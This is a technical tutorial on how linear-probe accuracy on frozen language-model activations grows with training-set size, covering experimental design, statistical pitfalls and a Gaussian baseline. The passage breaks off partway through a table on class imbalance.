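# Probe accuracy and training-set size: how to read and test a sudden rise

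## Probes on a frozen model and what can grow with sample size

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries, such as whether a statement is true, and AI developers also use them to monitor deployed models with little extra compute. Training a probe leaves the network unchanged.

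A probe's score usually rises with the number of labelled examples in its training set. Sometimes it stays near chance for a while and then climbs. Whether the climb can be a representation "emerging" in the network depends on what the plot's horizontal axis measures.

### Activations, labels and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activations at that position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave models from the LLaMA-2 family true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They recorded the activations at the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, because swapping activations near that position changed whether the model then output "TRUE" or "FALSE". This gave one vector h and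 one true/false label per statement.

A linear probe turns h into a probability that the statement is true, σ(w·h + b), where w holds one weight per entry of h, b is an offset, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression finds w and b by optimisation on the training examples. The mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark needs no optimisation. In its basic form, w is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones.

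Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on a random 80% of a dataset and, when they tested on that same dataset, scored the probe on the remaining 20%. The held-out test set is essential because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labelling of those examples, even a random one, so its training score means very little.

Papers on probes often report three scores. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, usually with a probability threshold of 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, and chance level is 0.5. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. Lower log-loss is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets ln 2, about 0.69.

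Accuracy, AUROC and log-loss can respond differently to the same change in a probe. Suppose a probe gives two true statements probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, and two false ones 0.55 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy is 75%, its AUROC is 1, and its log-loss is 0.41. If a few more training examples lower the 0.55 to 0.49, accuracy rises to 100%, AUROC stays at 1, and log-loss falls to 0.38.

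Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that any such score depends on the original model, the data used to train it, the probe, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. He adds that hardly anyone had studied the effect of the probe dataset's size. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, list five earlier probe studies, only one of which had varied the number of labels.

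### Two axes along which the model changes

Some "emergence" plots have model size on the horizontal axis. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted mass-mean probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on the 67 datasets of a separate benchmark, BLiMP. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy over 100 random training draws was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5%.

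The smallest model, Pythia-14m, passed on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%), and Qwen3-14B passed on 63 (94.0%). Every probe had 1,600 training sentences, so extra probe data cannot explain the increase. The increase comes from differences between the models, although their activation vectors also differ in length, which changes the probe's task somewhat. The success rate counts how many datasets crossed a threshold, so it gives little information about how gradually the underlying accuracy rose.

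Researchers can also measure how probe accuracy changes over pretraining by probing each checkpoint that a developer saved while training one model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) does this for two open model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. The prompts list several entities, each paired with a task, then add distracting tokens and end with a question about one entity's task. The probe predicts that task from the activations at the end of the question. The Pythia prompts contain six pairs, so picking one of the listed tasks at random gives an accuracy of 1/6.

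To summarise each series they used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between training step and probe accuracy.

| Model | Checkpoints | ρ | p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | −0.24 | no |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | +0.47 | no |
| Pythia-1B | 14 | +0.89 | yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 7 | +1.00 | yes |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7 | +0.96 | yes |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14 | +0.85 | yes |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6 | +0.03 | no |
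| OLMo-2-13B | 17 | +0.68 | yes |

The larger Pythia models show a clear rise, and the two smallest end at about the 1/6 baseline. OLMo-2-7B shows no significant rise, although the OLMo-2 models on either side of it in size both improve. It has six checkpoints, so only a nearly unbroken rise could have reached significance, and the series stops early, at 34 billion training tokens. Ravulapalli and Chadha call it underpowered, and its p-value of 1.00 is not evidence that nothing develops at that size. All the OLMo-2 rows deserve some caution because the release omits the code for those probes, so outsiders cannot check how it chose the layers.

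A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a rise is gradual or sudden. A value of +1.00 means only that each checkpoint scored higher than the one before it.

Probe accuracy can fail on this axis in the opposite way, by reaching its ceiling too soon. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes for 164 concepts had a median accuracy of 0.653 on an untrained network and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. Accuracy was then too close to 1 to be much use for ranking later checkpoints.

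Emergence during pretraining is still real. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed Pythia models at five sizes, with ten random initialisations each. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, at a step that varied with the initialisation and came earlier on average in larger models. Copying attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position) from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it recovered most of the capability. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that a one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a linear direction. In both cases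 the weights changed, and the later network computed something that the earlier one did not.

### The axis along which it does not

A probe's learning curve plots its accuracy against n, the number of examples used to train the probe. To produce one, a researcher runs the model once over all the texts and saves the vectors, and could then delete the model. The researcher trains one probe on 32 of the saved examples, another on 100 and another on 1,000, and scores each on the same test vectors. All the vectors are computed before any probe is trained, so they don't depend on n.

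Because the model is frozen, the function from text to activations is the same at every training-set size, and no new representation can form as the set grows. Only the probe's estimate of w and b changes. If the curve jumps, the cause must be how that estimate depends on the training examples or how the score depends on the estimate.

The argument also requires the layer and token position to stay the same. An experimenter who picks the best layer afresh at each n is comparing different vectors, even though the model hasn't changed. The word "frozen" can also mislead. In a learning curve it describes the model, which stays fixed while the probe is refitted at each n, but Ravulapalli and Chadha use it for a probe that they fit once and then apply to later checkpoints of a model in training. Over a run of reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of such a probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714,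 while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), a study of models that generate motion, shows how far the estimate alone can change a conclusion. It compares a readout that uses a single input feature with a linear probe on 512 features from a layer. In one comparison, the single feature does better with small training sets, and the layer probe overtakes it only somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. An experimenter who stopped at 50 would have ranked the single feature higher, even though the model was the same. The study treats a lead as evidence about the model only if it persists as the training set grows.

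Wu and Wei varied both model size and n, which makes their effects easier to separate. Their probes had to tell true statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" from near-copies with a wrong answer, and they measured error as 1 − AUROC on a fixed test set of 36,000 examples. With n fixed at a million labels, a probe that takes in all layers had an error of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.056 on the largest (72 billion), a difference between models rather than between sample sizes.

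Within each model, the error started near chance and fell towards a floor as labels were added. The 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to cover half of that distance, and the 72B model needed about 240. On the fitted curves, 1,000 labels take the small model about a tenth of the way and the large model about four fifths. Someone who stopped at 1,000 labels could easily report that the large model represents truth and the small one barely does, even though the small model's error would keep falling with more labels.

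Still, the shape of learning curves showed a large difference between two sets of activations, 8,200 against 240, so such curves can be informative even when the model is frozen. Probe accuracy normally rises smoothly with training-set size even though the representation never changes, so a rise alone reveals little about the representation. The training-set size at which accuracy rises might reveal more, as might a stretch of the curve that is steeper than expected.

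### Present, accessible and used

Part of the confusion around "emergence" comes from one phrase, "the model represents X", that covers claims of very different strength.

Information about a label is *present* in the activations if some function, however complicated, could recover the label from them. This is a weak standard, since the raw text often meets it too.

Structure in a model is *accessible* if a given type of probe can recover it from a given number of examples, n. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a linear probe's accuracy as a measure of whether the structure is linearly accessible, separately from whether the rest of the network uses it. Accessibility depends on the probe and on n, so it can grow along a learning curve without any change in the model. This kind of probe needs about 8,200 labels to get half-way on the 0.5B model, but it makes no sense to claim that the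 model acquired a representation of truth at that point.

Information is *used* if the model's output depends on it, which a probe score alone cannot show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that the probe may have picked up a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and that later layers may ignore the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions in the activations, so the score cannot identify which direction the model relies on, if any.

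Marks and Tegmark give an example of this last point. They added the directions found by their logistic-regression and mass-mean probes, one at a time, to the activations of false statements to test whether the model would then treat those statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on the city statements, logistic regression scored 0.13 and mass-mean scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the statements in that test.

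Other interventions also show that accessible information can have little effect on behaviour. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to close nested brackets. A probe could partly recover the nesting depth (its predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67), yet removing the direction it used did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. The models may still use depth, however, because further tests suggested that it helps steer the attention.

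In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe but had little influence on the output flipped about 6% of the model's true/false answers. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, and removing random features flipped 1%. Over five resamples of the data, the gap was narrower, with 10.5% flipped for features high on both and 5.9% for those high only in the probe.

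In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, though, editing activations along a probe's gradient improved a language model's handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the model did use what the probe had found. The probe's score looks the same whether or not the model uses that information. More training examples do not help, because the probe still only predicts from stored vectors. Finding out whether the model uses a direction requires changing the activations and running the model again.

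## Setting up the learning curve

A learning curve takes a few hundred probe fits, each of which needs little compute once the activations are on disk. The main difficulty is that a choice with little effect on any one probe can change the curve's shape if that effect varies with training-set size.

Suppose a researcher has 50,000 chat messages, ten from each of 5,000 conversations, and a harmful/harmless label for each message. The researcher has also saved one activation vector per message, with d = 4,096 entries, from a layer and token position chosen beforehand.

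### The test set and the split

The first step is to choose a large test set and use it for every probe on the curve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, instead kept training and test examples at a ratio of four to one, so they tested a probe with 256 training examples on only 64 examples. That suited their goal of planning the size of a whole dataset, but on a learning curve, the small test sets at the left end would add variation unrelated to training. For a probe that is right 75% of the time, the standard error is about 5.4 percentage points with 64 independent test items and 0.4 with 10,000.

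The researcher should split the data by conversation, so that all messages from one conversation land in the same set. Here the test set could hold 1,000 conversations (10,000 messages), leaving 4,000 (40,000 messages) as the training pool. Messages from one conversation share a topic and usually a label, so a probe can do well on a test message by recognising the conversation. If the researcher split by message instead, the share of test messages with another message from the same conversation in the training set would be about 9% at n = 512, 54% at 4,096 and 97% at 16,384. This leak grows with n, so it could produce a rise in accuracy by itself. The same problem arises when a dataset contains several statements about one entity or several sentences built from one template.

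In Wu and Wei's datasets, the natural group is a minimal pair, two examples with opposite labels that differ only in the words that decide the label. Both examples belong on the same side of the split. If training examples are also drawn in whole pairs, n = 32 means 16 pairs, with balanced labels. Wu and Wei built six such datasets because they could not use public safety datasets to track a probe's accuracy from very few labels to its ceiling. In many of the public datasets, the words alone reveal the label, and probes reach the ceiling almost at once.

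### Sizes and training draws

Training-set sizes should be evenly spaced on a log scale. Adding 32 examples to a training set of 32 can change a probe a great deal, but adding them to a set of 16,000 changes almost nothing, so even spacing on a linear scale would put most of the points on the flat part of the curve. Wu and Wei used ten sizes from 32 to a million, each about 3.2 times the one before. That spacing is enough to show the overall shape but coarse for locating a jump. With d = 4,096, both d and 2d would fall between two neighbouring sizes on their grid, about 3,200 and 10,100.

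The learning curve needs extra points near n = d and n = 2d. A least-squares probe without a penalty can fit any labels exactly until n passes roughly d, and a linear classifier can usually separate randomly labelled examples until n nears 2d. Test scores can dip around either threshold and then recover, and on a sparse grid the recovery may look like a sudden rise. In the example, doubling n from 32 to 16,384 gives ten sizes. Adding points at 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.25 times d, and at the same multiples of 2d, brings the total to 18.

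At each size the researcher should train on several random draws, perhaps 20, because a single draw of 32 messages may be unusually clean or odd. Wu and Wei ran three seeds per setting. A standard deviation estimated from three results is uncertain by about 50%, compared with 16% from 20 results. Zhu and colleagues ran five seeds on each subset of their data, which measures variation from the optimiser's randomness but not from the choice of examples.

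Draws at different sizes can be nested or independent. For a nested series, the researcher shuffles the pool once and trains on the first 32 messages, then the first 64, and so on, then repeats the process with a new shuffle. Each training set contains all the smaller ones from its shuffle, so an odd batch among the first 32 messages affects every later point. For a plain average, the errors at n and 2n have a correlation of √(1/2), or about 0.71. The weights of a mass-mean probe are the difference between two such averages, so its neighbouring points tend to move up or down together. A single nested series therefore looks smoother than a series of independent draws, and a statistical test that assumes independent points will give the wrong p-value.

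Nesting gives a more precise estimate of the gain from n to 2n examples, because the sampling noise shared by the two training sets partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A researcher who nests should record which shuffle each result came from and treat all the results from one shuffle as a single observation. A fresh draw at every size is simpler to analyse.

Near the top of the curve, training sets drawn from the same pool overlap too much to be independent. Two random draws of 16,384 messages from a pool of 40,000 share about 41% of their messages, and the spread of a plain average across such draws is about 23% smaller than it would be across independent samples. Wu and Wei trained on up to a million labels from datasets of at most a million examples, so at the largest size, the training sets for different seeds can hardly have differed.

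### Fitting each probe

Standardising the activations means subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training draw alone. If they came from the whole pool, the probe with 32 examples would also benefit from the other 39,968, which would help it far more than it would help a probe with 16,384, and the curve would not show what 32 examples alone can do. Using only the draw adds some noise. With 32 examples, each standard deviation is off by about 13%, and an entry that barely varies within the draw can become very large when divided by a number close to zero. Setting a small minimum value for the standard deviation prevents that. A researcher with plenty of unlabelled text may reasonably standardise on all of it, but then the horizontal axis counts only labels, and the write-up should make this clear.

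Most linear probes minimise the average log-loss plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², that keeps the weights small. The best λ depends on the number of training examples, n. In a standard analysis of penalised least squares, the λ that minimises an upper bound on the error shrinks as 1/√n, so it is about 177 times smaller at a million examples than at 32. A λ tuned at the largest size is then too weak at the small ones, where the probe overfits and may stay near chance even when a well-tuned probe would not. When its score does rise, the rise looks steeper than it would with proper tuning. A λ tuned at the smallest size is too strong at the large ones and can lower the highest score the probe reaches.

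Using the software's default setting doesn't avoid the problem. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, multiplies the sum of the losses by a constant C. With C fixed, the penalty relative to the average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, falling by a factor of 31,250 over the same range.

The researcher should therefore choose λ afresh for every training draw, by cross-validation within the draw. The draw is divided into parts, again by conversation, and the probe is trained on all parts but one and scored on the one left out, until each part has been left out once. If a separate validation set is used instead, its labels also count towards the number the probe needs. In the smallest example above, Zhu and colleagues used 256 training examples and 64 validation examples, so the probe depended on 320 labels. The researcher should also record the chosen λ, because if it changes abruptly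 between the same two sizes where the score jumps, the tuning may well have caused the jump.

Many training scripts run for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training set, so larger training sets get more updates. With 64 examples per update, 50 epochs amount to 200 updates at n = 256 and 51,200 at n = 65,536. The small-n probes may stop close to their starting weights, and the curve may rise simply because the optimiser ran for longer. Zhu and colleagues capped training at 50 epochs and stopped earlier if the validation loss had levelled off for five epochs. They still got some badly fitted probes, which they blame for instability in their estimates.

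The amount of data can also be confused with the number of updates when the model itself is fine-tuned. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) attribute an apparent effect of the amount of fine-tuning data to the number of updates rather than the diversity of the examples. Their result concerns fine-tuning, so it only suggests what could happen to a probe.

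Logistic regression with a penalty is easy to train to convergence at every n, because it has a single best solution and a solver that uses the whole training set at each step can run until the gradient is nearly zero. Without a penalty, the log-loss has no minimum when the probe can separate its training labels perfectly, as it usually can when n is below d. The weights then keep growing for as long as the optimiser runs.

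### What to save

For every probe, the researcher should save the predicted probability for each test item, together with n, the draw, the identities of the training examples, λ, and whether the solver converged. In the example, 18 sizes, 20 draws and 10,000 test messages give 3.6 million probabilities, or about 14 megabytes. A researcher who keeps only the average accuracy at each size cannot compare two probes item by item, switch from accuracy to AUROC, or account for the test messages coming in groups of ten from the same conversation.

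Saved predictions also help identify failed fits. Zhu and colleagues tried the variational MDL probe, which takes into account how compactly one can describe the probe along with the labels. With a uniform prior, which is a common setting, the probe usually gave every input the same label, so its accuracy was 0.5. On a plot of average accuracy, this looks the same as a model that carries no information about the property, but the individual predictions show the repeated label.

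### Planning the sample size from a pilot study

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a way to plan a dataset's size before paying for all the labels. It applies to comparisons between two set-ups, such as the same kind of probe on representations from two models. A small pilot study gives each set-up a score, R1 and R2. A generalization bound, B, then limits how much worse the trained probe can be than the best probe of its type, except with a small probability δ. If B is less than half the difference between R1 and R2, errors of that size in the two scores cannot reverse their order. The recommended training-set size, n, is the one at which B equals half the difference.

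For a finite set of possible probes, the standard bound is

B = √( 2 (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / n ),

where |H| is the number of probes in the set. A linear probe belongs to a finite set because a computer stores each of its d weights, and the offset, in a limited number of bits, here 32. Zhu and colleagues put |H| at 2^32 × (d+1). With d = 4,096, this gives a bound of 0.039 at n = 65,536, and about 40,000 examples for a bound of 0.05. (These figures assume δ = 10^−8, the value that best fits the recommendations in their tables.)

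The count is wrong. Each of the d+1 numbers can independently take any of 2^32 values, so the possibilities multiply and |H| is 2^(32(d+1)), just as a lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations rather than 30. The correct count raises ln|H| from about 30 to about 91,000, and the bound at n = 65,536 becomes 1.67. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so this bound is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 73 million examples.

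The ACL Anthology, which hosts the published version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, lists no correction or revision. One of the paper's tables also seems to contain a smaller error. A pilot difference of 0.0492 leads to a recommendation of 158,315 examples in one comparison, while a difference of 0.049 leads to 40,001 in another, even though the second involves a probe with more weights. Setting the bound to the whole difference instead of half would produce this factor of four.

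The bound of 73 million examples has to hold for any data, so it is no guide to the right sample size for a linear probe. Real activations can be far easier to learn from. In Wu and Wei's experiments, the probe on the largest model was halfway to its ceiling after about 240 labels.

Zhu and colleagues therefore base their recommendations on their power simulations, not on the bound. Power is the probability that a statistical test detects a real difference. They estimated it by simulating McNemar's test, which compares two probes using the test items that only one of them gets right. They counted a power of 0.8 as sufficient. They took the data from SentEval, a collection of sentence-classification tasks with 120,000 sentences each, and the representations from BERT (an early language model), GloVe (a fixed set of word vectors) and InferSent (a sentence encoder).

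| Comparison | Task | Training examples at sufficient power | Recommendations from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | spot swapped words | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and GloVe | past or present tense | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| BERT and InferSent | sentence length | about 3,000 | 10,285 to 95,156 |
| BERT and InferSent | spot swapped clauses | about 4,000 | 100,153 to 1,128,961 |
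| Logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | sentence length | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| Logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | spot swapped words | not reached at about 65,600 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

The ranges in the last column come from pilots of different sizes. In the first five rows, every recommendation exceeds the size that already gave enough power, which Zhu and colleagues take as confirmation of their method. This is weak confirmation because the recommendations are roughly 3 to 280 times larger than necessary, and almost any large number would have met that standard. For the last row, they conclude that there isn't enough evidence of a difference between the two probes and call the huge recommendations meaningless.

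The recommendations are also unstable, because n is proportional to the inverse square of the pilot difference. For BERT and GloVe, the difference was 0.0492 in a pilot with 256 test items and 0.0091 in one with 4,096. The second difference is 5.4 times smaller, so the recommended dataset is 29 times larger.

The simulations are more useful for planning a learning curve, because they show how much the required test-set size depends on the comparison. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.1 to the GloVe vectors, 1,024 test items were enough to tell the noisy vectors from the originals on the tense task. With a variance of 0.03, it took up to 16,384 items.

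The number of test items needed to detect a difference between two probes depends on how often they disagree, as well as on the size of the difference. Suppose their accuracies differ by 3 points. If they disagree on 13% of the test items, McNemar's test needs about 1,100 items for a power of 0.8 at the 5% significance level, but if they disagree on 40%, it needs about 3,500. The researcher can estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot that saved its predictions for each item, then use simulation to choose the test-set size at the values of n that matter most.

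This kind of planning has two limits. McNemar's test requires testing both probes on the same items, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it cannot compare probes for different tasks. It also treats the two trained probes as fixed, so it does not account for variation between training draws. A pilot with one training draw at each size may show a clear difference that another draw would reverse, and a larger test set would not reveal this.

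## The curve to expect from an unchanging representation

A jump in a learning curve is a rise over a short range of training-set sizes n that is steeper than some stated smooth curve allows. The first smooth curve to compare against is the one a probe produces when the representation is equally good at every n. A simple statistical model gives a formula for this curve. On the usual plot, the curve stays near chance, rises quickly and then levels out, even though the representation has not changed.

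### Two classes and an averaging probe

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the activations of positive examples scatter around a mean vector m of length s, while those of negative examples scatter around −m. The scatter is independent normal noise with variance 1 in each of the d entries. A training example is then x = y·m + z, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and z is the noise.

The probe's weights are the average of label times activation over the n training examples:

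w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Multiplying by the label flips every negative example to the positive side, so each term in the sum is m plus independent noise. Averaging keeps m and shrinks the noise, giving w = m + e, where each entry of the error e has variance 1/n. With equal numbers of the two classes, w is half the weight vector of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe, so it points in the same direction.

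The probe classifies a new example correctly when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity equals w·m plus normal noise with variance |w|², so the probe's accuracy is Φ(w·m / |w|), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The error e points in a random direction, which in high dimensions is almost at right angles to m, so w·m is about s². Each of its d entries adds about 1/n to its squared length, so |w|² is about s² + d/n. Hence

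accuracy ≈ Φ( s² / √(s² + d/n) ) = Φ( s / √(1 + d/(n s²)) ).

The s in the numerator is the distance from each class mean to the best boundary, in units of the noise, and the maximum accuracy is Φ(s). The fraction d/(n s²) is the ratio of the squared length of the error in w, d/n, to the squared length of the signal, s². When this ratio is large, the weights are mostly noise and accuracy is near 0.5. With d = 4,096, s = 1 and n = 32, the ratio is 128 and accuracy is 0.535.

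Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, prove a general version of this result for the limit in which n and d grow in a fixed ratio. In their simulations with d = 300 and nine classes, the predictions matched the measured errors almost perfectly. (Anyone checking the formula should use their general expression for two classes. The simplified one they print for the symmetric case has lost a factor of s, so it is right only when s = 1.)

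They also show that averaging is the best method here when the classes are balanced and nothing is known in advance about the direction of m, so the slow start is not a weakness of this probe. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*, analysed penalised classifiers, including logistic regression, on the same kind of data and found that a suitable penalty can bring them to the same optimum in some cases. Without a penalty, a probe can follow a very different curve near the interpolation threshold, the sample size above which it can no longer fit its training labels perfectly.

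### Linear and logarithmic axes

For d = 4,096 and s = 1, the formula gives the following curve, with a ceiling of 0.841. Each n after the first is about 3.2 times the one before. The gains are calculated from unrounded accuracies.

| n | Accuracy | Gain over the previous row (points) | Gain per 100 added examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.535 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.561 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 316 | 0.606 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
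| 1,000 | 0.671 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 3,162 | 0.745 | 7.4 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.800 | 5.5 | 0.08 |
| 31,623 | 0.827 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.836 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The third column gives the slope of the curve on a logarithmic axis. It grows until n is about 1,500 and then shrinks, so the curve is S-shaped. The last column gives the slope on a linear axis, which falls throughout. The same data therefore show a take-off on the logarithmic plot and diminishing returns on the linear plot.

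On a linear axis, the curve is concave throughout for every d and s. The argument of Φ can be written as s√(n/(n + a)), with a = d/s². The ratio n/(n + a) flattens continuously as n grows, and both the square root and Φ (for positive arguments) preserve that flattening.

The curve is S-shaped when n is plotted on a logarithmic axis. At small n the formula reduces to about 0.5 + 0.4 s²√(n/d), so every fourfold increase in n doubles the distance from chance. Equal steps along the axis therefore multiply that distance by a constant factor, and the curve appears to accelerate until it flattens near the ceiling. Any smooth learning curve that starts at chance and ends at a ceiling has an inflection on this axis, so an inflection alone is not evidence that the representation changed.

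Hong and Hong (2025) raised the same issue about plots of training time in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They asked whether sudden transitions appear on a plain axis of training steps or only after taking logs, and they report one on the plain axis in a model with 3.6 million parameters. This rules out the axis as the cause. But one of the quantities they tracked was the number of correct words produced by a model that writes letter by letter. A word is correct only if every letter is, and an all-or-nothing score like this can produce a jump by itself.

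### What moves the take-off

The formula depends on d and n only through their ratio, so doubling d doubles the number of examples needed to reach any given accuracy. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape or ceiling.

The separation s has a stronger effect because it also changes the ceiling. The half-way size is the n at which accuracy has covered half the distance from chance to its ceiling. With d = 4,096, it is about 5,000 for s = 0.5, 990 for s = 1 and 116 for s = 2. The corresponding ceilings are 0.69, 0.84 and 0.98.

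A difference in separation could explain part of the gap between Wu and Wei's smallest and largest models, whose half-way sizes differ by a factor of 34. In the Gaussian model, AUROC is Φ(√2·t) wherever accuracy is Φ(t), so the two models' scores at a million labels imply values of s of roughly 0.65 and 1.1. At equal d, that difference would change the half-way size by a factor of four or five. That leaves a factor of about seven unexplained, though the calculation is rough because Wu and Wei's probe used all layers at once. The length of the activation vector probably doesn't explain the rest, because larger models usually have longer vectors, which should delay the rise.

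Correlations between entries are a better candidate. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Let λ₁ to λ_d be the noise variances along the principal axes, and v the variance along m. Repeating the derivation gives the same formula with s/√v in place of s and an effective dimension in place of d:

d_eff = (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / v².

d_eff can be far below d or far above it. If the noise has variance 1 along 100 directions, including that of m, and none elsewhere, d_eff is 100, and with s = 1 the half-way size falls from 990 to 24. If instead the variance along m is still 1 but 100 other directions share a total variance of 4,096, about 41 each, d_eff is about 168,000 and the half-way size is about 41,000. The ceiling is 0.841 in every case.

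The second example explains why high-dimensional variation helps a probe learn from few examples, as Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) argue in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*. They measure dimension by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals d when all d variances are equal and falls towards 1 as one direction dominates. Their comparison holds the total variance fixed. Spreading that variance over more directions makes the noise in the training average less likely to line up with the noise in a test example, so the probe makes fewer errors. Removing noise directions also helps, but that reduces the total variance.

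Li and colleagues' formula predicted the error of an averaging classifier well when they tested it on image categories that a vision network had not been trained to recognise, with one, two or five examples per class. In the formula, the number of examples divides the dimension term but not the overlap between the signal and the classes' own directions of variation, so this overlap limits the accuracy that more examples can achieve. Their short version omits the overlap between the two classes' noise, which *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* includes. That term is necessary when both classes vary along the same directions, as true and false statements about the same cities presumably would.

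A related error formula in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* contains the product of the training-set size and the participation ratio, so doubling either one has the same effect, other things being equal. Because of this trade-off, differences between representations can show up with a small training set but not with a large one. In *When predict can also explain* (2024), some candidate representations contain the full signal plus irrelevant noise dimensions. With few examples, an averaging classifier does worse on the noisier candidates, but its error still goes to zero as examples accumulate, for any finite amount of noise.

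A researcher who sees accuracy rise suddenly only at a large training-set size should therefore check the spectrum of the activations before drawing conclusions about the concept. Standardising each entry helps if a few entries have very large variances, but it doesn't remove correlations between entries.

### The Hill curve

Real activations don't follow the Gaussian model exactly, so it is useful to have a flexible curve to fit to the measurements. The Hill curve, which biochemists use for responses to a dose, has two parameters besides the chance level and the ceiling:

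accuracy = chance + (ceiling − chance) · n^g / (n^g + h^g).

Here h is the half-way size and g sets the steepness. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n^g gives 1 / (1 + e^(−g(ln n − ln h))), which is a logistic curve in ln n. The curve goes from 10% to 90% of its rise as n grows by a factor of 81^(1/g), which is 81 when g = 1, 9 when g = 2 and 3 when g = 4.

On a logarithmic axis, every Hill curve is an S centred on h, whatever the value of g. On a linear axis, it has an inflection only if g exceeds 1, at

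n = h · ((g − 1)/(g + 1))^(1/g).

On a linear axis, the curve is steepest at 0.58h when g = 2, after a quarter of its rise, and at 0.14h when g = 1.2, after a twelfth of its rise. When g is 1 or less, the curve is concave from the first example onwards. A fitted g well above 1 therefore implies that returns to additional examples increased for a while, which an S shape on a logarithmic axis is not enough to show.

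The Gaussian baseline is close to a Hill curve but not identical. With s = 1, it goes from 10% to 90% of its rise between n = 30 and about n = 12,500, the same range as a Hill curve with g = 0.73. Matching the slope at the half-way size gives a g of 0.75 to 0.86, depending on s. So an averaging probe on an unchanging Gaussian representation never reaches g = 1. A g of 1 or more is steeper than this baseline, but that alone doesn't show that the representation changed, because some estimators have a true threshold in n.

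Estimates of g also depend on the ceiling. If the largest n is only a little above h, a low ceiling with a high g fits the points about as well as a high ceiling with a low g. An estimate of g is therefore unreliable if the curve hasn't levelled off.

### Scores that create a take-off

Everything so far assumed balanced classes. Many properties that people want to detect are rare, and then accuracy behaves quite differently.

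Suppose 10% of examples are positive. A well-calibrated probe labels an example positive only when the evidence outweighs the prior odds of nine to one against. While the weights are mostly noise, no example provides that much evidence, so the probe labels everything negative and is right 90% of the time. The next table uses the same d and s as before, with the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

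| n | Positives predicted per 10,000 test items | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.586 |
| 316 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.647 |
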